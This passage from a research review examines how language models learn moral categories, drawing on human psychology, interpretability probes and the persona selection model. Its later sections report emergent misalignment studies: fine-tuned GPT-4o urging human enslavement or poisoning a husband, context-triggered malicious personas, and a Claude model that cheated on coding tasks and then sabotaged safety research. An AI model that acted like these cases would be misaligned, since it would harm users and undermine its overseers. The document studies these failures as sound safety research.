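where a higher score means more willingness to sacrifice one person for several. Overall $g$ was 0.23, which is small. It was 0.32 for personal dilemmas such as the footbridge, where the harm is direct, and only 0.11 for impersonal ones and 0.12 for judgments of everyday behaviour. If different concepts were responsible, one might expect a larger effect between unrelated languages, whose concepts presumably differ more. Zhu and colleagues found almost no difference (0.23 for languages in the same family and 0.21 for languages in different ones). This last comparison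 is weak, however, because only 17 of the effect sizes came from unrelated languages.

Costa and colleagues think a foreign language weakens emotion. Earlier research had found that emotional phrases produce a smaller skin response in a foreign language, and pushing a man to his death is upsetting to imagine. In a less upsetting version, where the reader diverts the trolley with a switch, language made almost no difference (81% against 80%).

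Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, tested this explanation by asking Chinese students how distressed each dilemma made them. Those who read in English reported less distress about both the switch and footbridge dilemmas, but this reduction did not account for the change in their moral judgments. Geipel and colleagues suggest that a foreign language makes it harder to recall rules learned in childhood. Parents teach children not to push people or keep other people's wallets, but they don't teach rules about railway switches. Consistent with this, German speakers in another of their experiments were more tolerant of keeping the cash from a lost wallet when they read about it in English.

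Dias Costa (2026), in *Does a Foreign Language Make Us More Rational*, suggests that people look more utilitarian in a foreign language because working in one takes effort. In her view, it is easy to say in a foreign language that five is more than one, and much harder to explain why it is wrong to use a man to stop a trolley. She cites studies that measure concern for consequences and concern for moral rules separately. Both fall in a foreign language, but concern for rules falls further in dilemmas like the footbridge, so people look more utilitarian without caring more about saving lives.

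This fits some of the evidence well. In the experiment by Costa and colleagues, the effect was larger for less proficient speakers (32 percentage points against 20). Dias Costa also cites a study that found the effect between Swedish and French but not between Swedish and Norwegian, which are much more alike. But participants using a foreign language did better on a short reasoning test than those using their own, which is surprising if they were struggling. Dias Costa acknowledges that across 44 studies, interfering with people's thinking in other ways had no significant overall effect on judgments about such dilemmas.

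The explanations based on emotion, childhood rules and effort could all be true, and none of them requires people to have different moral concepts in each language. Someone who reads the footbridge dilemma in a foreign language still knows what killing is and that it is wrong, but the rule against it carries less weight with her at that moment. Perhaps moral words learned in a classroom affect people less than the ones their parents used when they were angry.

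### How children learn what is done

The first experiment by Costa and colleagues offers weak evidence that culture also matters. None of the Koreans who read the footbridge dilemma in Korean would push the man, compared with 28% of the English speakers in the United States who read it in English. The groups were small, but both read the dilemma in their native language, so using a foreign language cannot explain the difference.

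Enculturation is the process by which a person takes on the practices, norms and concepts of a community. Joseph Henrich and other cultural evolution researchers study how norms and skills spread and change as people learn them from one another. Many of them think people lived under norms for so long that natural selection shaped their genes, giving them mental traits specifically for learning and enforcing norms.

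Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, agrees that people learn the content of norms from others, such as whether cousins may marry, but disagrees that they inherit special mental equipment for norms. She thinks children start with general abilities that many animals share, and learn from other people how to think about rules and when to feel guilty, much as they learn to read. Reading is important in many societies, but it was invented too recently to have its own inherited machinery. Heyes presents her theory as one to be tested, and the dispute is still open. If she is right, people get more of their moral outlook from culture than even most supporters of cultural evolution suppose.

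In her account, children start to follow norms before they can state them. A toddler gives away a toy and gets a hug, or watches another child get one. A Victorian child stands up when an adult enters the room because adults smile when she does and she gets in trouble if she stays seated. After enough repetition, she stands from habit. The feeling of standing up has also been paired with approval so often that it becomes pleasant in itself, and she no longer needs the smiles. What adults say about right and wrong matters increasingly in middle childhood, when children start to reason with explicit rules.

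Children also tend to assume that what is common is right. In one experiment that Heyes describes, researchers told children aged 4 to 13 that members of a group usually listened to a certain kind of music. The children disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and said things like "that's not allowed". Adults similarly mixed what is common with what is good when they learned about an invented hunting tool. Their idea of its normal length combined the lengths they had seen most often with the lengths the experimenters said worked well.

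*Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes young children as markedly selfish and notes that adults press them hard to share from about the age they start preschool. Researchers often measure sharing with games, such as one in which a player decides how much of a reward to give to somebody else. Children's behaviour in these games differs markedly between cultures by middle childhood, according to *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*. In the paper's own experiment, children adjusted their behaviour to the norms of a new setting after only brief exposure. The paper also cites research on the Hadza, a hunter-gatherer people whose camps differ in how much their members contribute to a common pool, even though people often move between camps. Newcomers may adapt to each camp, or people may choose camps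 that suit them.

### What words add to practice

Children usually encounter words, example and punishment together, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. Geipel and colleagues cite an analysis of how adults talk to children about conduct, in which 99% of the rules prohibited particular actions and parents often just said "No!", which to a two-year-old is a punishment as well as a word.

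People can learn some norms largely without language. Few people could say how much eye contact is appropriate with a superior, yet most manage it. Rats and birds can also learn by watching what happens to others. Practice and sanction probably matter most for motivation, since on Heyes's account repeated approval makes a child enjoy doing the right thing.

Children rely more on words to learn norms that are hard to observe. A child who has never seen cousins marry cannot tell from that alone whether marriage between cousins is forbidden or just rare. Words can also teach children whom a norm is meant to protect. Heyes reports that when Western parents talk about a picture book with their children, they mention fairness more often to explain why members of their own group deserve help than to explain why outsiders do. A child could easily learn from this that fairness is mainly for one's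 own group, though the parents may not intend to teach it.

### How far a model resembles a child

A model in pretraining has no body, no friends to lose and nobody to punish it. In Heyes's account, a child is hugged and scolded for years before she can discuss why. A model learns in nearly the opposite order. Pretraining exposes it to far more moral commentary than any child will hear, and it doesn't receive anything like reward or sanction until post-training. Where post-training scores only what a model says, it resembles correcting a child's opinions about sharing without ever giving her anything to share. Human upbringing therefore gives more reason to expect a model to learn people's evaluative categories from text than to expect it to acquire their motivation.

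A model might be closer to someone who learned a foreign language in class. She knows what its moral words mean, but they seem to affect her less than those of her first language. A model learned all its languages from text, without being scolded in any of them. But it also has no first language in the human sense, so there is no baseline for how strongly moral words should affect it.

Text describes some of what a model misses, such as how people blush, sulk and stop speaking to their brothers. But writers look for good stories, so they are more likely to write about a son who abandons his mother than one who phones her every Sunday. A model trained on prediction learns what is common in writing, which can be quite different from what is common in life. If models also tend to treat what is common as right, as people do, they could get a distorted idea of what is normal.

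There is also a reason to expect language to influence models more than it influences people. In the human experiments, what people see and hear usually limits the effect of language. Russian speakers can still see the squares while doing a separate verbal task, and Dutch speakers have heard enough large objects make low sounds to resist the idea that low notes are thin. A girl whose family calls her uncle generous can notice that he never shares his food. A model that learns only from text can check what it reads only against other text, although many models now also learn from images. Small effects in people are therefore weak evidence that the effects in models will be small.

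This argument is about the influence of text in general, and it doesn't imply that any one language strongly influences a model. Most large models learn from many languages, which makes them a little like the linguist who Whorf thought would be most nearly free of the constraints language puts on thought. Researchers can test directly whether a model's values change with the language of the prompt.

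Developers can also run the experiment on models that Pepinsky rules out for babies. They can change one thing in the training text and keep the rest the same, as Tice and colleagues did with text about AI. Researchers can hardly do this with a human family, because parents who teach their children the word "filial" usually also expect their children to visit them.

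## How predicting text builds moral categories

During pretraining, a model's error on each token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that gave the right token a probability of 0.02 has an error of 3.9, and one that gave it 0.2 has an error of 1.6. A model can lower its error by learning what people praise and blame.

Suppose in a story Tom reads his sister's diary aloud at dinner. The next sentence begins "In the morning he knocked on her door to", and the next word is "apologise". A model that has learned only which words tend to follow "to" will give "apologise" a very low probability, but one that treats reading out a diary as something people apologise for will give it a much higher one. The second model will also be better at predicting that the mother shouts, that the sister takes a week to forgive him and that the narrator calls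 him spiteful.

If a model learned each of these links separately, it would need 50,000 of them to connect, say, 1,000 kinds of wrong with 50 kinds of reaction. With an internal marker for "this was a wrong", it needs only 1,000 links leading to the marker and 50 leading away from it. The marker also helps with acts that are rare in the training text, such as forwarding a friend's medical results to the whole office, provided the model can tell that they resemble familiar wrongs. But different wrongs draw different reactions. People apologise for reading diaries and go to prison for fraud, so one would expect a model to learn several categories and some idea of degree.

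A model can learn these categories without adopting anyone's moral judgments. But predicting text is unlikely to teach it a distinction that matters in life if nobody writes about it. If McDowell is right about thick concepts, the model can't learn to predict where "cruel" will appear from purely descriptive features.

Evaluative categories would therefore be useful to a model, but a model won't necessarily learn them, so researchers have looked for them inside trained models.

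### Good and bad in word statistics

The early evidence came from programs much simpler than language models. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) used GloVe, which gives every word a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in web text. Words that appear near similar words get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how similar two lists are, with 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.

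To find out whether a word $w$ has good or bad associations, they compared it with a set $A$ of pleasant words and a set $B$ of unpleasant ones:

$$s(w) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B}\cos(w,b)$$

As an invented example, suppose "rose" has similarities of 0.42 and 0.38 to two pleasant words, and of 0.15 and 0.11 to two unpleasant ones. The averages are 0.40 and 0.13, so the score is the difference, 0.27, and "rose" is closer to the pleasant words.

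Caliskan and colleagues reproduced in GloVe a range of biases that psychologists had found in people. Some were harmless, such as a preference for flowers over insects, and others concerned race and gender. GloVe's training data had no labels for which things people like, so the information must have been in the text.

However, this score measures something cruder than a moral category. "Funeral" and "fraud" both appear near unpleasant words, but only fraud is wrong. A word can also have a bad score when nobody thinks badly of what it names. "Cause" seems neutral, for example, but people write about causing bad things, such as accidents, far more often than good ones. *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep* identified a set of words like this, which people rate as neutral although they usually appear near positive or negative words.

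Language models contain a richer version of the same pattern. Psychologists have long asked people to rate words on scales such as soft to hard, and found that three broad dimensions account for most of the differences: good or bad, strong or weak, and active or passive. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) compared ratings of 360 words on 32 such scales, collected from 1,750 Americans, with the internal representations of two Llama models.

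A language model processes text in a series of layers, and after each one it holds a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. Kozlowski and Boutyline subtracted the hidden states for "bad" from those for "good", did the same for nine similar pairs such as "great" and "terrible", and averaged the differences. This average is a direction in the space of hidden states, and a word's position along it can serve as the model's rating. These positions correlated with the human ratings on all 32 scales, with coefficients from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8. The dimension that explained most of the variation ran from positive to negative in both the people and the models. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) describes the same leading dimension in three sizes of Gemma, and *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) suggests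 that English, Polish and French largely share it.

When Kozlowski and Boutyline pushed a word's hidden state along one scale's direction, the model's ratings of the word also changed on other scales, roughly in proportion to how closely the directions aligned. A model in which "good" lies close to "beautiful" might therefore inherit the human habit of thinking well of handsome people. But the prompts were formatted as chats with an assistant, so these results don't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training.

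### Ordinary concepts from text alone

Base models provide cleaner evidence about pretraining. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested only base models, using a reverse dictionary task. Each prompt gave example descriptions paired with the right words, then a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", for which the model had to supply the word. The largest Llama 3 model they tested gave exactly the right word 80% of the time after one example and 89% after 24.

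They also checked whether the model was simply copying, by pairing the tested description with a random letter. With no other examples, the model answered with that letter. As they added correct pairs for other concepts, it increasingly gave the proper word instead, so its answers seem to have depended partly on how concepts relate to one another.

The hidden states behind these answers were organised much like human concepts. They placed 91% of objects in the category that people had chosen, such as animal or food. They also predicted people's ratings within a category, such as the speed of different animals, with a median correlation of 0.82. The model did worse at choosing the odd one out of three objects. It matched people's choices 52% of the time, and the highest possible score was about 68% because people disagree with each other. Its worst errors involved colour and texture. Xu and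 colleagues note that people blind from birth also know colour differently from sighted people.

Most of these concepts are of objects, and moral concepts could be easier or harder to learn from text. They may be easier because what makes a remark spiteful depends so much on what people said before and after it. They may be harder because people disagree more about what is unfair than about what the moon is. How closely models match human concepts also varies by subject. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compared five models with 20 people on 766 words and found that larger models resembled people more, but not equally on all ten dimensions of meaning.

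### Five kinds of moral concern

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* tests moral concepts directly, using Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concern into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Some psychologists reject this division and think people judge acts wrong because they see them as harming someone. The paper presents its results as support for the five-part view.

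The researchers started with about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each foundation, such as a man snickering at a cancer patient's bald head. GPT-5-mini wrote most of them on the model of an older set, and people checked them. Another 200 or so described breaches of social convention. The direction for care at a given layer is then

$$v_{\text{care}} = \text{mean hidden state for care scenarios} - \text{mean hidden state for convention scenarios}$$

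They then gave each model real Reddit posts that people had already sorted by moral concern, and measured how far each post's hidden state lay along each direction. If $v_{\text{care}}$ captures care, posts about care should lie further along it than non-moral posts. The scenarios had similar lengths and the moral ones were not consistently gloomier than the others, so the directions probably reflect more than length or a negative tone.

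The researchers applied this test to seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and to the seven assistants built from them. All 35 combinations of base model and foundation passed. This is good evidence that pretraining produces some moral structure.

The separation is weak, however. The paper measures the chance that a randomly chosen moral post lies further along the direction than a randomly chosen non-moral one, so 50% would mean the direction doesn't distinguish them. Every combination scored above 55%, but the best base model averaged only 66%, and the median for loyalty was 56%. The researchers also took each score from the layer with the clearest separation, which raises the scores. On the other hand, Reddit posts are messy, and a method trained on tidy one-sentence scenarios may miss much of what a model represents. The figures are therefore better evidence that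 the categories exist than of how distinct they are.

The researchers compared each base model with its assistant and concluded that post-training reorganizes this moral structure but does not introduce it. They measured the separation between moral posts and comparison posts in units of the typical spread within a group, and the base models scored from 0.16 to 0.71. Post-training raised the score for care by 0.35 in the smaller Llama model and the score for sanctity by 0.25 in Mistral. In the smallest Qwen model, it lowered all five scores by between 0.09 and 0.34. It also made the Llama models more consistent. In the smaller one, the moral posts fell on the wrong side of the comparison posts in 33% of layers before post-training and 4% after.

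The claim that post-training doesn't introduce the structure is well supported, since the base models already had it. But some of the changes that "rewires" refers to are large. An increase of 0.35 is about half the strongest separation in any base model, and different companies' training moved the same foundation in opposite directions. A developer may not have to teach a model what care is, but may still strongly influence how clearly the model distinguishes care from mere convention.

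### Finding the categories one looks for

Because the researchers chose the five foundations in advance, the 35 successes can't establish that a model has five moral categories. Suppose a model had only one moral category, "wrong", and treated convention as something else. Scenarios about cruelty, cheating and treachery would all still differ from the convention scenarios, which serve as the non-moral baseline, so all five directions would pass the test.

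Comparing the foundations with each other is more informative, and *Tracing Moral Foundations* does this in an appendix. Loyalty and authority nearly coincided in all 14 models, with distances between 0.06 and 0.27. Moral Foundations Theory traditionally groups fairness with care, but in 12 of the models fairness lay closer to authority. Sanctity was on its own in 12 models, although the theory groups it with loyalty and authority. The models seem to have roughly three clusters: care, sanctity, and a mixture of the other three. That is still more than one, which counts against the simplest harm-based view, but it isn't the theory's arrangement either. (Surveys of people outside the West don't always reproduce the theory's groups, so the models may be no odder than some human populations.)

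*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) found something similar in OLMo, Ai2's family of models. Simple classifiers could use hidden states to identify which foundation a sentence involved with almost perfect accuracy. But when the researchers grouped the foundations only by similarity, the theory's groups did not appear at any layer. A classifier trained to find five categories can succeed even if the model doesn't organise its moral knowledge around them.

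The same problem affects the finer-grained part of *Tracing Moral Foundations*. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into a small number of active components called features. They picked out the features closest to each moral direction and had GPT-5.1 describe the web text that activated them most. GPT-5.1 could assign each feature to one of the five foundations or to none, and people reviewed its labels. Some results are convincing, such as separate Llama features for physical suffering and emotional distress. But a Qwen feature for low-calorie, nutritious food also counted as care, a Llama feature for job titles such as "assistant professor" counted as authority, and one for the quality of medical evidence counted as fairness. Probably no one would have called these features moral without starting from the list of foundations.

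In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) had an assistant version of Qwen judge 175 statements on topics such as abortion, and found the direction along which its hidden states varied most. That direction strongly predicted the model's support or opposition (a correlation of 0.89). Pushing the hidden states along it also changed whether the model called news headlines positive or negative.

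The direction was also almost identical to one that separated true from false statements about the alphabet. When Lu and colleagues pushed the model towards a wrong answer, it tended to invent reasons for that answer, for example that "ice" comes before "house" because *i* comes before *h*. They conclude that the model judges what is good and what is true on a single scale.

This finding may be compatible with the five foundations, because the two could describe different stages of the same process. Lu and colleagues studied a model that was about to give a verdict. A model might first sort acts into several moral categories and then combine them into approval or disapproval, much as a judge may consider cruelty, dishonesty and breach of trust separately before issuing a single ruling. If so, what counts as one of a model's moral categories depends partly on which stage researchers examine.

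### Reading a category and using it

A language model's hidden states could contain moral information that the model doesn't use, as a by-product of something else. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* notes that its classifiers identify where moral information is readable but don't show that the model relies on it. Xu and colleagues likewise warn that models may not use their human-like concepts when they generate ordinary text.

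A direction that researchers can read may also be only one of many that carry the same information. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) identified a direction for pleasant and unpleasant emotion in a small Qwen model and then removed it. A classifier could still tell positive from negative sentences almost as well, with its score falling from 0.909 to 0.907 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Removing a randomly chosen direction made even less difference, so the identified direction carried some of the information, but the model also held that information elsewhere.

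To show that a model uses a category, researchers have to change the model's representation of it and see how the output changes. *Tracing Moral Foundations* added each moral direction to the models' hidden states while the models answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers shifted steadily with the amount added. In most of the cases tested, ten individual features had at least as much effect as the whole direction. The interventions also shifted the models' self-described politics as research on people would predict.

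So the directions can influence moral answers, but pushing a hidden state along one of them may produce an effect that the model seldom produces by itself. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* reduces this concern by using activity that the model generated itself. For 73 pairs of closely matched prompts ending in "is morally", it copies one component's output from the run on one prompt into the run on the other. In all 14 models, including base models, this swap shifted the moral answer for some components.

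Even these components might not be specifically moral. They could respond to any "should", including etiquette and warnings against risky shortcuts, or just to the word "morally". The argument from prediction gives no strong reason to expect a model to separate morality from other norms, because people scold others for bad manners and recklessness as well as for theft, and are likely to use many of the same words.

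### Moral judgments without human labels

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, take a different approach and let base models sort the cases themselves. They use an algorithm from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), which starts from the idea that developers shouldn't need to teach a model concepts it has already learned. Given a pile of claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", the algorithm looks for the set of true and false labels with the highest score, where roughly

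$$\text{score} = \sum_i \log P(\text{label}_i \mid \text{claim}_i,\ \text{all the other labelled claims}) - \text{penalty for contradictions}$$

The algorithm uses the base model's probabilities to score how predictable each label is from all the others. It starts with a few random labels, then repeatedly proposes new ones and mostly keeps those that raise the score. It uses no human verdicts, and the researchers check only the final labels.

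Alizadeh and colleagues tried this with four base models on 2,024 everyday moral claims, and the labels matched human judgments at least 81% of the time. This was better than the chat versions of the same models did when asked directly, and about as good as models fine-tuned on human labels. When the researchers asked the smallest Llama base model directly, it did little better than chance. It evidently had the information to separate right from wrong in most of these cases but did not use it in its answers.

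The models did best on common sense. On items like "I fed my neighbor's dog the expired meat", the method raised the small Llama model's accuracy from 65% to 86% and Mistral's from 67% to 96%. On utilitarian items, which ask which of two experiences is more pleasant, they rose only to 60%. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of adding up consequences for many people. But one of their examples only compares two endings to an afternoon of hide-and-seek, one where a little brother giggles every time he is caught and one where he gets tired enough to nap without whining. A simpler explanation is that people often write about who was in the wrong but seldom about which of two pleasant experiences was better.

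This is stronger evidence than a classifier can provide, because the labels come from the model's own predictions. It does not show that the model would have produced the category unprompted, since the claims already contain words like "polite" and "wrong". The algorithm also works only for concepts that are prominent in the base model, so a failure could mean that a concept is either absent or weakly represented. The judgments used to measure success also come from a fairly narrow group of people. English-speaking crowdworkers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote many of the test cases, and one benchmark excluded cases that people disagreed about. Other cases came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the models' pretraining data may well have included those threads and their verdicts.

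Alizadeh and colleagues also tested the models on human rights, with 38 statements about 213 groups of people. The base models gave the wrong answer in 12% of cases on average, the chat models in 10%, and the labels from the algorithm in 4%. All of them made fewer errors when a statement said that a group *should* have a right than when it said that the group *has* it. The researchers take this to mean that the models have learned people's aspirations against prejudice. But some of the errors may not be moral errors. For example, an answer denying that homeless people are equal before the law could reflect contempt for them or describe how courts treat them.

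## How moral categories come to guide behaviour

Being able to tell kind acts from cruel ones doesn't obviously make a base model favour either. It can continue a story about a nurse who sits up all night with a patient or one about a nurse who steals from him, and it has to understand the difference to do either well. An assistant built from the same model usually sides with the patient. Researchers therefore want to know how moral categories that a model can recognise come to guide its behaviour. One prominent answer is that the model learns to play a character who cares whether an act is kind or cruel.

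### The persona selection model

A persona is a character, with traits and aims, that a model can simulate in text. According to the persona selection model, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the assistant, which is the character users talk to. Marks and colleagues credit the idea to Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus (both 2022), Hubinger and colleagues and Shanahan and colleagues (both 2023), Byrnes (2024) and nostalgebraist (2025).

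Even a base model can work as a crude assistant. When early researchers showed such a model 14 conversations in which an assistant behaved helpfully, it continued in the same way. Post-training makes a character like this the default and gives it a more definite personality.

If this is right, it is easier to explain how a model goes from recognising a value to acting on it. People in stories and on web forums mostly act in line with what they care about. To predict an honest character, a model has to predict both that she will speak well of honesty and that she will hand back the extra change. A developer who gets the model to play an honest assistant should therefore get some honest conduct too, even in situations absent from training. The assistant would then hold some values, although the base model would still resemble Williams's observer, who understands values without holding them.

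Human writing also contains many hypocrites, and a model can simulate them too. If post-training rewards only what the assistant says about honesty, a convincing liar will score as well as an honest character. A reader commenting on *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an essay about superintelligent AI, worries that developers might reward a persona that only displays virtue, and that it could turn on people once it had power, without any change in its values.

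Some of the odd things assistants say about themselves fit the persona selection model well. When someone asked Claude why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a blazer and a red tie. Anthropic presumably didn't train it to say this. More likely, post-training left parts of the character unspecified and the model filled them in from the people it had read about.

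Marks and colleagues also use the idea to predict what a model learns from a training example. If training makes the assistant give answer $y$ to request $x$, they ask what sort of character would do that, and expect the assistant to become more like that character. Taken literally, this is Bayes' rule:

$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, c)\,P(c)$$

Here $P(c)$ is the probability, before the example, that the assistant is character $c$, and $P(y \mid x, c)$ is the probability that this character would give the answer $y$.

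### Training on insecure code

The best-known evidence is an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), described in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, such as one for a function that copies a file, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Nothing in the data called the code insecure or mentioned ethics.

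The model learned to write insecure code, but it also said that AI should enslave humans, and when a user complained about their husband, it suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze. It gave malicious answers 20% of the time to a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time to a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

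The training did more than remove the model's inhibitions. Models fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests were much less likely than the code-trained model to give malicious answers to innocent questions such as "What's your wish?" The code-trained model also still refused to provide a recipe for napalm.

Other kinds of bad answers have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including law, health and car maintenance. The model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice did not have this effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment in 27% to 35% of answers after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

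Writing insecure code and poisoning muffins are very different tasks, and the obvious connection is that a malicious person might do either. A learner with no concept of human character could have learned to write flawed code without changing its opinions about husbands. GPT-4o seems instead to have generalised using a category that people apply to each other. According to Quanta Magazine, AI seems to distinguish good from bad but "just doesn't seem to have a preference".

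Another of the group's experiments shows even more clearly that the category comes from humans. They fine-tuned models on numbers with sinister associations, such as 666 and the neo-Nazi code 1488. When someone then asked for a way to make a quick buck, a model replied, "Scam, steal, lie, cheat, manipulate." The number 1488 is harmless in itself, so a model can connect it to fraud only if it has learned what sort of people use it.

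A simpler explanation than a character might be that training just pushed the model towards the bad end of a general scale, like the one Lu, Song and Wang found in Qwen. One result that Marks and colleagues cite is hard to explain that way. Researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late 19th century. Old bird names are neither good nor bad, but someone who uses them is more likely to be living in that period.

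### When the user asks for insecure code

Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a class on security. These models did not show the broad misalignment. The assistant's answers were identical, so learning to write flawed code cannot be enough to cause it.

Bayes' rule gives a neat explanation. Suppose the assistant could be one of three characters, with these invented probabilities:

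| Character | Probability before training | Writes flawed code unasked | Writes flawed code when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 0.1% | 60% | 95% |
| Careless | 10% | 30% | 95% |
| Competent and honest | 89.9% | 1% | 95% |

One unrequested flaw raises the probability of malice from 0.1% to about 1.5%, although carelessness is still far more likely. After ten such flaws, the probability of malice reaches 91%. When the user asks for the flaw, all three characters are equally likely to comply, so the example provides no evidence about which one the assistant is. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play.

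The literal version can't be right. By the same calculation, malice should be practically certain after 6,000 examples, but only 6% to 20% of GPT-4o's answers were malicious. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that 500 distinct examples had little effect. So each example must count for much less than a full piece of evidence. Marks and colleagues themselves consider it somewhat too strong to treat fine-tuning as updating on evidence in this way.

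A sceptic could add that careless people write most insecure code, so if GPT-4o had only become careless, supporters of the persona selection model could have claimed that as a success too. The supporters can reply that they predict only a rise in malice, which is what happened. That is fair, but predicting the size of the rise in advance would be much more impressive.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned the control condition into a training method. They train the model with an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then remove the instruction when the model is in use. In one test, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without the instruction, the model answered in English, still often in capitals. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure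 code examples prevented most of the misalignment. Marks and colleagues describe a similar result at Anthropic. Training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research, but not when the researchers had explicitly asked it to cheat.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change overall. This explanation applies to Spanish as well as to malice, and it doesn't depend on the model simulating characters. The control condition is therefore consistent with the persona selection model but offers little independent support for it. Their results also suggest that the model's concept of malice is broad. Training it to express unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, caused some misalignment too, and the instruction to be evil reduced it.

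The control condition can also cause misalignment, though at first it seemed not to. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on the requested insecure code and then asked their test questions in a similar setting, where the user was preparing materials for a class. The model gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while models trained on secure code almost never did. For GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3%. In GPT-4.1, at least, asking for the insecure code mainly limited when misalignment appeared.

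In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The model seemed harmless when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. People also behave differently in different company, but few become malicious only in settings related to fishing. Dubiński and colleagues think that models can learn "conditional personas", which appear only in certain contexts. If so, a model can learn human categories of character, but how they guide its behaviour can depend on cues that no human would consider morally relevant.

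### Characters inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked inside GPT-4o for the cause of emergent misalignment. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activity as it processed some of its pretraining data, which gave 2.1 million features. They identified the features that became more active after the model was trained on bad answers, and tested which of them changed its behaviour.

One of the ten most influential features is called the "toxic persona" feature because it was most active on quotes from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Since the feature also responds to ordinary text about such characters, fine-tuning probably didn't create this persona from scratch.

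The other influential features had different effects, and several involved sarcasm. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, while a satire feature did produce factual errors. This is further evidence against a single scale from good to bad.

Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and training strengthens those that score highly. They rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, for giving bad advice. Its reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona". A score carries far less information than a written example, so they suspect that the training used an idea of ill will that the model already had. The misalignment is also easy to reverse. After the original insecure-code training, about 120 examples of secure code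 reduced GPT-4o's misalignment to 0.1%.

Training an assistant on text about villains is not enough to make it behave like one. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening one of them in a Gemma model produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Of a million web pages they searched, many of those that activated such features most were about villains, domination and abuse. But models trained on these pages didn't become coherently malicious. The highest rate of misalignment was 4.6%, in a model that produced incoherent answers about a third of the time.

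When Vetter and colleagues had another model write new questions and answers based on the same pages, training on this material raised misalignment to as much as 10.8%, with few incoherent answers. They could not tell whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written style caused the increase. They suggest that fine-tuning may attach a character from pretraining to the assistant's role. This fits the distinction between having a category and acting on it, since a model can know a great deal about villains without acting like one. A model's state before the narrow training also seems to affect how misaligned it becomes. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could partly predict how misaligned a model's answers would be from its activity on the same questions before that training.

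*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a related method, which computes a persona vector from a plain description of a trait such as "evil". The calculation is like the one *Tracing Moral Foundations* used for care, but it compares answers that show the trait with answers that don't. Adding the vector to the model's activity strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Marks and colleagues point out that the same vectors are involved whether a prompt or further training brings out a trait. They take this as a sign that training can select a character much as a prompt does.

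In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and bard, and answer 240 questions in each role under five instructions. They averaged the model's activity for each role and found that the main difference between roles was how much they resembled the model's usual assistant. Evaluators and consultants were close to it, while ghosts and bards were far from it. They defined the assistant axis as the model's average activity as its usual assistant minus the average across the roles.

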